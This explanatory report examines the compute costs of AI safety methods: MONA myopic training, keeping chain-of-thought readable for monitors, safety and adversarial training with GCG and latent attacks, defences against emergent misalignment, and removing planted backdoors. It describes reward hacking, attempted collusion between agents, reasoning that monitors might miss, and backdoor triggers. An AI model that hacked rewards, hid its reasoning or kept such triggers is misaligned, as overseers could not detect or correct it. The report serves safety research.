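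When the researchers removed approval entirely, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. Approval therefore mainly helped the agent complete the task, while the short horizon prevented the hacking. In another test, they started with an agent that always hacked, and training it with MONA made it behave as intended.

### Lower reward or worse performance

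MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary RL in all three settings, but it performed better by the developer's own standard:

| Setting | Measured reward, ordinary RL | Measured reward, MONA | Performance by the intended standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Higher | Lower | MONA much better on unseen tests |
| Loans | Close to 1 | About 0.4 | MONA close to the best possible without nationality |
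| Camera, before the cost of moves | About 2 | About 1 | About 0 for ordinary RL and 1 for MONA |

A compute overhead calculated from measured reward would be meaningless here, because no amount of extra training would get an agent that ignores nationality a reward above 0.4 on the loan task. An overhead calculated from intended performance would be negative, because the baseline performed worse by that measure after the same training.

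Neither calculation predicts the overhead on ordinary tasks, because the researchers designed these settings to make hacking likely and easy to see. If a task offers no profitable hack, measured reward and intended performance agree, and the myopic agent can at best match a fully optimised baseline. In a fourth setting, a series of auctions, the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to collude. The agents tried colluding but settled on the same bidding strategy as under MONA.

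### A reproduction with learned approval

The camera experiment gave the agent approval calculated from the correct behaviour, which no real overseer could provide. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this with approval from two simple classifiers. One predicted how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and the other how likely it was to belong to a hack, and the difference between the two predictions became the reward.

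| | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that DeepMind released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the training. The third comes from Heath's own run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath also ran most configurations with only one seed.

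The fall in hacking from 91.5% to zero is weak evidence that learned approval is safe because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The agent's average return was −0.363, roughly what we would expect if it wandered until time ran out in nearly every episode where it didn't succeed. The 88-percentage-point drop in intended behaviour is equally hard to interpret, since longer training might recover most of it or bring the hacking back.

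Heath's second classifier learned from examples of hacking, so someone had to be able to recognise hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can.

### The dispute over forgone efficiency

Before MONA, the research organisation Ought (2022) argued that supervising the process could make AI systems more capable on long tasks, because a developer often can't observe the outcome in time to train on it. For such tasks, outcome-based RL can't serve as a baseline, and training on approval could have a negative overhead.

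In *Thoughts on process based supervision*, an essay about essentially the same method, Steven Byrnes expects the tax to be "super high" for very capable AI, though perhaps zero or negative for the systems of the time. He imagines an AI designing an aeroplane that proposes asking a supplier how it tempers the steel in its bolts. To reward this properly, the auditor has to recognise it as the one useful proposal among thousands that look similar. That requires the knowledge the AI has built up during the project, so the auditor might have to redo much of the work. Proposals to gather information are even harder to judge, because the auditor can't tell whether the AI is really uncertain.

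Byrnes assumes an AI quite different from a language model, and his objection seems weaker for current agents. A model judge can read the project's whole history, including the agent's written reasoning, which gives it much of the missing context. But it still has to predict which steps will prove useful, whereas ordinary RL can assign reward after the results are known.

The MONA paper shows mathematically that a myopic agent learns an optimal policy if approval equals the true future value of each action under the best possible policy. If approval instead comes from the future value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as that expert. How much efficiency myopic training gives up therefore depends on how good the overseer's foresight is. The first result is not very reassuring when the reward is flawed, because the best policy for a flawed reward may itself be a hack.

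Some tasks need little foresight. *COBALT* (2026) trains models to write a program and revise it after failed tests, which it treats as a "one-step recoverable" task, meaning that a bad action does limited harm to later steps. A bad draft wastes one attempt, but the model can still write a correct program next. The best immediate action is then also the best long-term one, so training on a short horizon should lose little. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) uses this property by scoring each program with a learned verifier that ignores earlier attempts. Preparing an experiment or building a large piece of software needs more foresight, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

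Farquhar and colleagues expected that MONA might reduce performance. Their example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which in 2016 played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. An overseer would not have approved of the move, so a program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. They advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, which were weak enough that developers could still detect and correct reward hacking.

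A critic in the discussion of the grant guide argued that developers should put their safety effort into other measures, such as monitoring or using weaker models where possible. He would change his mind if the tax were tiny, or if good evidence emerged of catastrophic long-term hacking that nobody could see. A MONA researcher replied that the method could improve quality even when the problem is hidden. For example, ordinary RL might teach a coding agent to leave out error checks to make programs faster, and the developer might blame the resulting failures on bad luck. If a MONA agent's code later caused fewer bugs, the developer could measure the benefit. The researcher agreed that nobody knew how large the tax was, and thought the biggest open question was how to provide approval that makes an agent perform well.

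Nobody appears to have published a measurement of MONA's overhead on long agent tasks. When a reader of the original post asked for tests on tasks that were not chosen for allowing reward hacks, the researchers replied that they had tried more realistic settings early on but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step RL working. The core team had since moved on to other work.

A developer can estimate in advance how much compute judging will take, but has to measure the forgone efficiency directly. To do so, the developer would train the same model on the same tasks with both ordinary and myopic training, and score both agents on a trusted test that neither method uses as a reward. The equivalent compute is the amount the ordinary run has used when it first reaches the myopic agent's final score. The test has to be much harder to hack than the training reward, or the myopic agent will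 look worse than it is.

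## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Reasoning language models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and developers can have another model, called a monitor, read it for signs of misbehaviour. To keep this text informative, developers can avoid designs that reason in internal states instead of text, leave out training signals that distort the reasoning, or reward informative reasoning directly. So far, avoiding internal reasoning appears to require little or no extra training compute. Rewarding informative reasoning can increase RL compute by a few percent or add several times the original amount, depending mainly on how long the model's answers are and how the software scores them.

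### What developers want from the text

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model hacked its reward. The study used 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost all of them, reading the model's reasoning worked substantially better than reading only its actions and answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists this monitoring as one of several layers of safety, alongside safety training, behavioural tests and automated code review.

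Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler measure in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). A language model rates the reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several frontier models scored high on both, but the researchers warn that a change in training or architecture could lower these scores.

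OpenAI has added monitorability results to its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, for reasoning models from o3 to GPT-5.4. Its 2025 study found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though monitoring was imperfect, and that two of OpenAI's large RL runs had not noticeably reduced monitorability. Readable reasoning is therefore largely a by-product of ordinary training. Keeping it uses extra compute only if the developer would otherwise have changed the model or its training, or wants more readability than ordinary training provides.

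### Looped models

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times on each token, so it can do more computation without more parameters or text. Four passes through one block take as much compute as one pass through four different blocks, so N in the formula C ≈ 6ND must count the block's parameters once per pass.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared looped and ordinary models that ran the same number of layers per token. A 410-million-parameter looped model that made four passes through its looped layers performed like a 580-million-parameter ordinary model, but took as much compute to train as a one-billion-parameter ordinary model. It therefore needed about 70% more compute than an ordinary model that performed equally well after training on the same amount of text. The disadvantage persisted in a test with about 20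 times the compute of their largest earlier runs.

Two other studies seem to contradict this. *Parcae* (2026) found that looping lowered loss at equal training compute and raised scores on a benchmark suite by 1.2 to 2.0 points. In *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters at Meta. Their two-loop models, trained on 80 tokens per parameter, reached a given loss with less compute than ordinary models trained on 160.

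The studies disagree mostly because their baselines differ. *Parcae* kept the number of parameters fixed, so its ordinary model could use additional compute only to train on more text. Meta trained its ordinary models on 160 tokens per parameter, eight times the usual rule of thumb, so they were also small for their training compute. When Ekbote and colleagues doubled the depth of an ordinary 300-million-parameter model, it reached a lower loss than the looped models at comparable training compute. Developers train small models on extra text so that they take less compute to run, but looping the whole model twice doubles the compute for every token it later processes.

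In *Truncate or Not?*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) also varied the model size. The scaling law they fitted to 230 combinations of model size, amount of text and looping favours no looping. The best looped design used two passes. A version with 344 million parameters reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.37 for an ordinary model with 471 million. It had 27% fewer parameters but took 8% more training compute. Looping therefore saves memory, and a developer who can choose the model's size needs no extra training compute to avoid it.

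Looped models can also write out their reasoning. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that looping alone gave only single-digit gains on reasoning benchmarks, while looping and written reasoning together gave more than the sum of their separate gains. A developer who adopts loops therefore has good reason to keep the written reasoning, although some of the model's reasoning might no longer appear in it.

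*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports the most striking result in favour of looped models. Ouro, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, correctly answered 8 of the 30 questions (26.7%) in the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, while an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered one (3.3%). The two models came from different developers, and Ouro used more compute per token, so the result is weak evidence about efficiency.

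### Replacing written steps with hidden states

Latent reasoning methods go further than looping and drop the written steps. In the simplest version, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, compared such methods with written reasoning on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems:

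| Model size | Written reasoning | Earlier latent method (CODI with SIM-CoT) | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| 1 billion | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| 3 billion | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

The earlier method kept up only in the smallest model. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) attributes this kind of decline to larger models using one table to read tokens in and another to predict them, which makes a hidden state a poor substitute for an input. The paper's method avoids this problem, and at 8 billion parameters it was nearly twice as accurate as Coconut, an early latent method.

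LOTUS, a method by Fan, Svete and Lee, inserts 150 blank positions between the question and the answer and runs the model over all of them six times. Training pushes each position towards the matching token of a written solution. At 3 billion parameters, the thinking phase took 133 milliseconds instead of 339. When the written solutions used full sentences, this phase took 141 milliseconds instead of 964, at about the same accuracy.

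LOTUS saves time but uses more operations. Its six runs over 150 positions take as much computation as processing 900 tokens. Judging by the time per step in the same tests, the written solutions averaged about 23 tokens, or about 65 when written in full sentences. LOTUS therefore used roughly 14 to 39 times as many operations for reasoning. It was faster because the processor handled all 150 positions together, and the researchers timed one question at a time, when most of the processor's capacity would otherwise be idle. RL software generates many attempts at once, so the advantage could shrink or disappear there. Supervised training gains nothing, because it already processes all the tokens of a written solution in parallel.

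*Sep-Latent* (2026) does reduce operations, using about 5.5 latent tokens per problem compared with more than 23 for written reasoning. But its accuracy at 3 billion parameters was 64.7%, almost 7 points below the figure for written reasoning in the table. So neither method reduces operations at equal accuracy.

If a better latent reasoning method cut RL compute by three quarters with no loss of accuracy, a developer who declined to use it would use about 6% more training compute when RL makes up 8% of its training compute, and 176% more when RL makes up 85%. The evidence on latent reasoning so far comes from models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on short mathematics problems, and is a poor guide to agents that reason for thousands of tokens.

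Latent reasoning can also be partly readable. When Fan, Svete and Lee passed LOTUS's hidden states through the model's ordinary output layer, the top prediction matched the token of the reference solution 71% of the time. But they had trained the hidden states to match written solutions, and a model that had to find its own way of reasoning might not produce such readable states.

### The monitorability tax

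A developer can also get more informative reasoning text by choosing a smaller model. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, gave each the same RL tasks, and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. One likely reason is that a larger model can do more thinking internally for each token it writes.

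The extra compute is needed to run the model, not to train it, and OpenAI calls it a monitorability tax. OpenAI's post marks some multiples on a graph but gives no general figure. If a model half as large has to write three times as many tokens, each answer takes 1.5 times the compute, a tax of 50%.

The same post also uses the term for the small loss of capability from spending extra compute on a smaller model's reasoning instead of the larger model's. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, uses it for the benefits a developer gives up by not training on the content of the reasoning. Only the meaning in the previous paragraph can be read directly as a multiple of compute in use.

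Using a half-size model that reasons for longer can raise or lower training compute, depending on how much of that compute goes to RL. Suppose the smaller model trains on as much pretraining text as the larger one and makes as many RL attempts, each three times as long. Its pretraining compute is then half the larger model's, and its RL compute is 50% higher. Total training compute falls by 42% if RL made up 8% of the larger model's total, and rises by 35% if RL made up 85%. A developer who already has both models needs no extra training.

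OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model noticeably departed from the pattern of the others. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, which resemble the training tasks, so the trade-off between model size and reasoning length may differ on other kinds of tasks.

### Training signals to leave out

A reward for reasoning that looks good to the monitor is the most obvious training signal to avoid. *CoT Monitoring* found that a little of this training made agents more capable and better aligned, but too much made their reasoning less reliable for monitoring. Leaving the reward out saves the compute for running the monitor during training, which is 2M operations per token for a monitor of M parameters. The lost benefits are harder to quantify, because the baseline would have to include just enough of this training to help.

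Developers also use length penalties, which give correct answers a higher reward when the reasoning is shorter. These save compute when the model is used and, as attempts get shorter, during RL. OpenAI notes that length limits create an incentive to reason less. If a penalty would have shortened attempts by 30%, training without it takes 43% more compute for the same number of attempts.

### A reward for informative reasoning

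Developers can instead add a training signal that keeps the reasoning tied to the answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues first proposed this in February 2026, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. Their reward estimates mutual information, a measure of how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. It needs no human labels or monitor verdicts.

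For each prompt, the model makes 16 attempts, each with its own reasoning zᵢ and output oᵢ. The software calculates how probable each output is after its own reasoning, and how probable it is on average after all 16 pieces of reasoning:

score = log p(oᵢ | zᵢ) − log [average of p(oᵢ | zₖ) over all 16 attempts]

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. If the reasoning makes no difference, the score is zero. The software divides the score by the output's length, multiplies it by a constant, caps it and adds it to the ordinary reward.

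The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks with flawed rewards. One was writing Python programs, scored on only two of three tests. Another was difficult mathematics, where the checker also accepted any negative number. The last was translating theorems into the proof language Lean, where any statement that compiled earned the reward. Another model then rated coverage from 0 to 4:

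| Reward during training | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor's approval and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility was above 3.9 in every case. The information reward clearly improved coverage in Python and Lean, but in mathematics it added almost nothing to what the monitor's approval had achieved.

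The information reward lowered accuracy in some tests but not others, and these results aren't enough to establish its typical effect. In a Python test with an accurate reward, adding the information reward sometimes lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's pass rate, though careful tuning mostly prevented this. The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It scored 81.6% with the information reward and 91.4% with the task reward alone. When the prompt explained how the information reward worked, it scored 90.0% with the information reward and 89.8% without it.

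The effect on reasoning length depends largely on the cap. In Python, the 3-billion-parameter model had a cap of 2 and wrote the shortest responses of all the setups compared, while the 7-billion-parameter model had a cap of 0.5 and wrote much longer ones. Raising the cap shortens the text, but it also lowered the larger model's rate of correct programs. The right settings also differ between models. One model's raw scores were almost a hundred times smaller, so it needed a much larger multiplier. A developer should therefore expect to use some compute on trial runs.

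The reward needs no extra attempts, but the software has to score each output by running the model over it 15 more times, once after the reasoning from each of the other attempts. This takes 30N operations per output token, compared with the usual 8N for every token of the attempt. If the output makes up 10% of an attempt and the software stores its computation for the reasoning, the reward adds about 38% to RL compute. For a one-word answer after long reasoning, it adds a few percent. If the software reprocesses the reasoning every time, the reward adds 375%.

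### Restoring readability after training

A developer can also apply the reward in a separate stage at the end. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested this on GPT-OSS-120B after 200 steps of training with a length penalty. Their new version of the reward focuses on the least informative three quarters of the reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, to discourage it from giving its words private meanings.

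The table shows a combined score for legibility and coverage, again from 0 to 4, how much of the lost score the new stage recovered, and how much of the penalty's token savings it kept:

| Test | Score before penalty | After penalty | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

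Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved. But the penalty had done only modest damage, so even the best recovery was less than 0.2 points on the scale. Both training stages used GPQA questions, which probably helps explain why the recovery was weaker on the other two tests.

This stage also needs a reference model, which brings the compute to 10N per rollout token before the extra scoring. With 16 attempts per prompt and outputs that make up 10% of each attempt, the extra scoring raises this to about 13N. If the stage used a tenth as many rollout tokens as the main RL run, it would add about 16% to RL compute. That is 1.3% of total training compute if RL makes up 8% of the total, and 14% if RL makes up 85%.

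## Training against attacks and correcting behaviour after pretraining

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and resist attacks. In most published cases, this training has used at most about 2% of pretraining compute. But some of it weakens the model's reasoning, and generating attacks to test the trained model can use over ten times as much compute as the training.

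### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained InstructGPT in three steps. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by people. They then had contractors rank the model's answers to other prompts and trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used RL to make answers with high predicted rankings more likely.

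They reported compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. These are the figures for the 175-billion-parameter version:

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on written answers | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RL, with pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should only use information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

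RL lowered InstructGPT's scores on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), HellaSwag, and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in pretraining text, and the contractors didn't like the answers any less. The 60 petaflop/s-days include the compute spent on that text.

The loss may also depend on model size. Canale cites a 2022 study in which similar training lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. Since every chatbot now gets such training, it is more useful for a developer to know how much scores fall with further safety training.

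### Safety training of reasoning models

Developers often train a model to reason and then train it to be safe, and the safety training can undo some of the reasoning gains. *Safety Tax* (2025) measured this effect on s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model. Fine-tuning on SafeChain, a set of safety examples with written reasoning, lowered average reasoning accuracy by 7 points. Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, a set of short refusals with almost no reasoning, lowered it by 31 points but prevented more harmful answers. DirectRefusal also lowered two other reasoning models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, by about 15 points each.

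Fine-tuning of this kind uses few operations, so nearly all of the overhead is forgone efficiency. The study included no baselines trained with less compute, so the lost points can't be converted directly into overhead. In the extreme case where safety training undid the entire benefit of reasoning training, the result would match a baseline trained without reasoning training. The overhead would then be about 9% if reasoning training made up 8% of total compute, and 567% if it made up 85%.

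*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sorts the remedies into better data and changes to the training method. To get better data, a developer can have a reasoning model write safety examples and then filter them, and generating the examples takes compute. One change to the training method is to freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning, which also saves a little compute because frozen parameters need no updates.

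*SAVeR²* (2026) uses RL instead. It first fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, then selects prompts of moderate difficulty and trains on rewards that a program can check. The method uses more compute than fine-tuning because RL takes more operations per token and the model must write several answers to each prompt, but it preserves more of the model's reasoning ability.

*SAVeR²* defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training, and counts the tax as zero if performance stays the same or improves. This leaves out the compute for all three stages. A stricter baseline would be a model that received the same compute as further reasoning training, which might well outperform a model whose "tax" was zero.

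### Searching for attacks and training on them

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and trains the model to respond properly to them. Each round needs a new search because the old attacks no longer work on the updated model.

A common search method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a short string of tokens to a prompt. It calculates how a change to each token would affect the chance of a bad answer, tries the most promising replacements and keeps the best one. It repeats this for dozens or hundreds of iterations, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass, plus a forward pass for each replacement it tries.

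Adversarial training can avoid trial and error by attacking the model's internal values instead of its input text. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) changes the input token embeddings, while latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the hidden states in later layers. Both can follow the gradient directly, but they still need several passes through the model to find a strong attack.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, counted the passes that each method needs for one update of the weights:

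| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 1 | 1 |
| Fail-closed alignment | About 2 | About 2 |
| CAT | 11 | 11 |
| LAT | 11 | 11 |

Fail-closed alignment starts from the finding that many attacks work by suppressing a single direction in the hidden state that triggers refusals. The method finds this direction, removes it while the model processes harmful prompts, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the new direction the model relies on, removes both directions, and trains again, for ten rounds in total. The training also keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

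The researchers tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six kinds of attack:

| Method | Average attack success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 88.5% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 77.6% |

The difference in attack success was not quite statistically significant, so fail-closed alignment achieved about the same level of safety with 5.5 times fewer passes and fewer unnecessary refusals.

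The ratio of 5.5 is only a rough guide to compute. Fail-closed alignment uses two passes because it processes harmful and harmless prompts separately. Combining them in one batch would halve the number of passes but leave the number of operations unchanged. The pass count probably overstates the compute for CAT and LAT, because searching for an attack doesn't require the derivatives used to update the weights. If ten of their eleven passes are for searching, each token takes 10 × 4N + 6N = 46N operations instead of 66N.

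For a large developer, the number of passes per example makes little difference to total compute. Ten rounds of training on about 9,700 examples of 500 tokens each come to 49 million tokens. Llama 3 8B, one of the models tested, was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the ten rounds take about 0.0003% of its pretraining compute with one pass per example in each round, and 0.004% with eleven.

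Coalson and Hong also estimate that using fewer rounds and less data, and updating only a small add-on, could cut the compute eightfold. However, using a quarter of the data doubled attack success on the smallest model, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

### Mixing good examples into fine-tuning

A developer may also need to protect a model while a customer fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as code with hidden security holes, can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to prevent this during fine-tuning.

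A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned without protection on four datasets of bad code or bad advice gave misaligned answers to general questions 4% to 26% of the time. Adding ordinary helpful examples equal to 5% of the data reduced this to between 0.6% and 4.4%, and increased fine-tuning compute by 5%. Choosing the examples carefully reduced the rate further, to between 0.3% and 1.5%.

The selection method looks for examples that a misaligned model predicts much worse than an aligned one. It runs K misaligned models and one aligned model over all the candidates, which the developer can then reuse for many customers. As a share of fine-tuning compute, this takes

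(K + 1) × candidates / (R × examples per run × runs)

where R is how much more compute training takes than a forward pass. With the paper's example of 3 misaligned models, 10,000 candidates, R = 9 and 100 runs of 6,000 examples, the share is 0.7%. The printed formula has the two dataset sizes swapped and would give 0.3%, but the paper's separate estimate of 0.7 GPU-hours against 80 agrees with the version above. Neither figure includes training the three misaligned models, which would add about 3% if each took one ordinary run.

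The 5% dose may not be enough for larger models. In single runs, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice with a 5% dose of randomly chosen examples still gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. Increasing the dose to 20% lowered this to 3%.

Kaczér and colleagues describe the overhead of another defence, a penalty for drifting from the original model, as negligible. By operation count, it is much larger than the overhead of interleaving. The penalty adds a forward pass, as a reference model does in RL. The extra pass takes about 2N operations per token, which is around 50% more compute here because fine-tuning only a small add-on takes about 4N. The penalty also stopped the model from learning arithmetic in which the plus and multiplication signs had swapped meanings. It got every such problem wrong, but with ordinary fine-tuning it got 30% right. The penalty did not harm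 performance on questions in Faroese.

### Adversarial training from small models to large ones

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how adversarial training changes with model size. They mainly used classifiers that give one of two answers, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Even their smallest model classified 98% of emails correctly, so they could compare models of very different sizes on the same task. An attack counted as successful if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

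Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On the film review task, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. But on the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, but they used more compute because each example takes more operations in a larger model.

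Canale used the published data to estimate how fast this compute grows, and set the analysis and decision rules before looking at the outcomes. The data covered eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each run twice on the spam task. In each training round, the software attacked 200 examples with GCG and then trained the model on 1,000 clean and attacked examples. Canale added up the compute, including the search for attacks, until attack success fell to 10% or less and stayed there at the next test.

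The compute needed for adversarial training grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it needed about 33 times as much compute. All the models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute grew about 340-fold. Adversarial training compute therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%. This is compatible with what Howe and colleagues found, since larger models need more compute in total but less relative to their pretraining.

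The other tasks gave lower exponents:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Checking whether two passwords match | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Comparing the lengths of two words | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

These results depend on training against a strong enough attack. Training against random strings of tokens instead of GCG would save compute, but no model of any size trained this way reached the 10% target on any task. The lowest success rate for GCG against these models was between 15% and 35%.

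The training recipe also changed with model size, which weakens the comparison. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attacks strengthened more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the small models' compute and made the exponent too low. For the four smallest sizes, which shared one recipe, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87. The code that estimated FLOPs also had a bug, which Howe and colleagues corrected by hand in some of their graphs. If the bug distorted the published figures by different amounts at different sizes, it would also have changed the exponent.

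The shares of 0.3% and 0.03% can't be applied to other models without adjusting for the length of pretraining. The smallest model was pretrained on almost 40,000 tokens per parameter, and the largest on about 115. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the same adversarial training would have taken about six times the smallest model's pretraining compute and about 0.17% of the largest model's.

### Correcting false answers, risky answers and flattery

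Classifiers are poor substitutes for chatbots, so Canale also ran a preregistered pilot on Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. The pilot covered seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all trained with the same recipe. Each run froze the model's weights and trained a small add-on until the model met a fixed target, without losing more than 2 points on MMLU.

The pilot dealt with four kinds of behaviour. For truthfulness, the model could choose the false answer at most 10% of the time. For stated dispositions, it could choose the risky answer at most 5% of the time in questions about seeking power or wealth, surviving, or accepting correction. For sycophancy, its answers could match the user's stated view at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The fourth was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in the model so that it gave a hateful reply whenever a prompt contained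 a trigger. This part used five models of up to 14 billion parameters.

The intervals below are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for testing several behaviours at once:

| Behaviour | Exponent for compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |
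| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Not measurable | |

An exponent of 1 means that models of every size need the same number of examples, because the compute per example grows in proportion to model size. An exponent below 1 means that larger models need fewer examples. By the preregistered rule, only truthfulness and stated dispositions had exponents clearly below 1, and even these exponents rise when the smallest models are left out.

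The truthfulness result is weaker than it looks because larger models start closer to the target. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%. Canale also tried a target of halving each model's own starting rate, and the exponent, measured the same way, rose from 0.09 to 0.57 (interval 0.10 to 1.00). The result for dispositions barely changed under a similar check.

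Larger models were more sycophantic, with matching answers rising from 61% to 96%, but they weren't clearly harder to correct. The one planned run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. Two runs added later needed only 128 to 256, and including them lowered the exponent to 0.83, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.15. One unlucky run at the largest size can therefore make a correction appear to need over ten times as many examples as it usually does.

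Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition tests on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exponents were −0.53 (−1.33 to 0.00) for truthfulness and 0.30 (−0.43 to 0.82) for disposition, so both stayed below 1. The truthfulness result held up in every further check. The disposition result depended on the smallest model, which never reached the target because it lost too much general ability. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an ordinary 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

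Some corrections also overlapped. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky answers by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14 points. Training against sycophancy had almost no effect on either. A developer who adds up separate estimates for truthfulness and dispositions may therefore count some work twice.

All of these corrections took very little compute. If each example has 200 tokens, even 4,096 examples amount to less than a ten-millionth of the 18 trillion tokens used to pretrain Qwen2.5.

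### The backdoor with an unknown trigger

When the developer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When the developer didn't know the trigger and could train only on ordinary prompts, 4,096 examples removed the backdoor from only one of the five models, the one with 3 billion parameters. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, most prompts that contained the trigger still activated the backdoor.

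A few hundred examples with the trigger had suppressed the backdoor, but at least 16 times as many without it usually failed to. More training compute wouldn't necessarily have helped, and a developer would probably do better to spend it on finding the trigger. The test may exaggerate how hard backdoors are to remove, though, because Canale put the backdoor in a frozen add-on, which the safety training could counteract but not change. Canale also used only one trigger and one run per size.

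### Testing, finding failures and attackers who adapt

Canale's estimates cover only training compute. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, testing whether they had met the target took 45% to 71% of the GPU time, so including it would roughly double or triple the total. The developer can't skip this testing, because it determines when to stop training.

The estimates also leave out the compute needed to find the failures. The pilot started from public sets of questions about known problems, but a developer with a new model has to discover what is wrong with it. Coalson and Hong's project gives an idea of how much compute this search can take. It used about 5,200 GPU-hours, 80% for producing attacks and only 6% for training models. The project compared many defences, so a developer with one model would need less compute in total, but producing the attacks could still take much more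 than the training.

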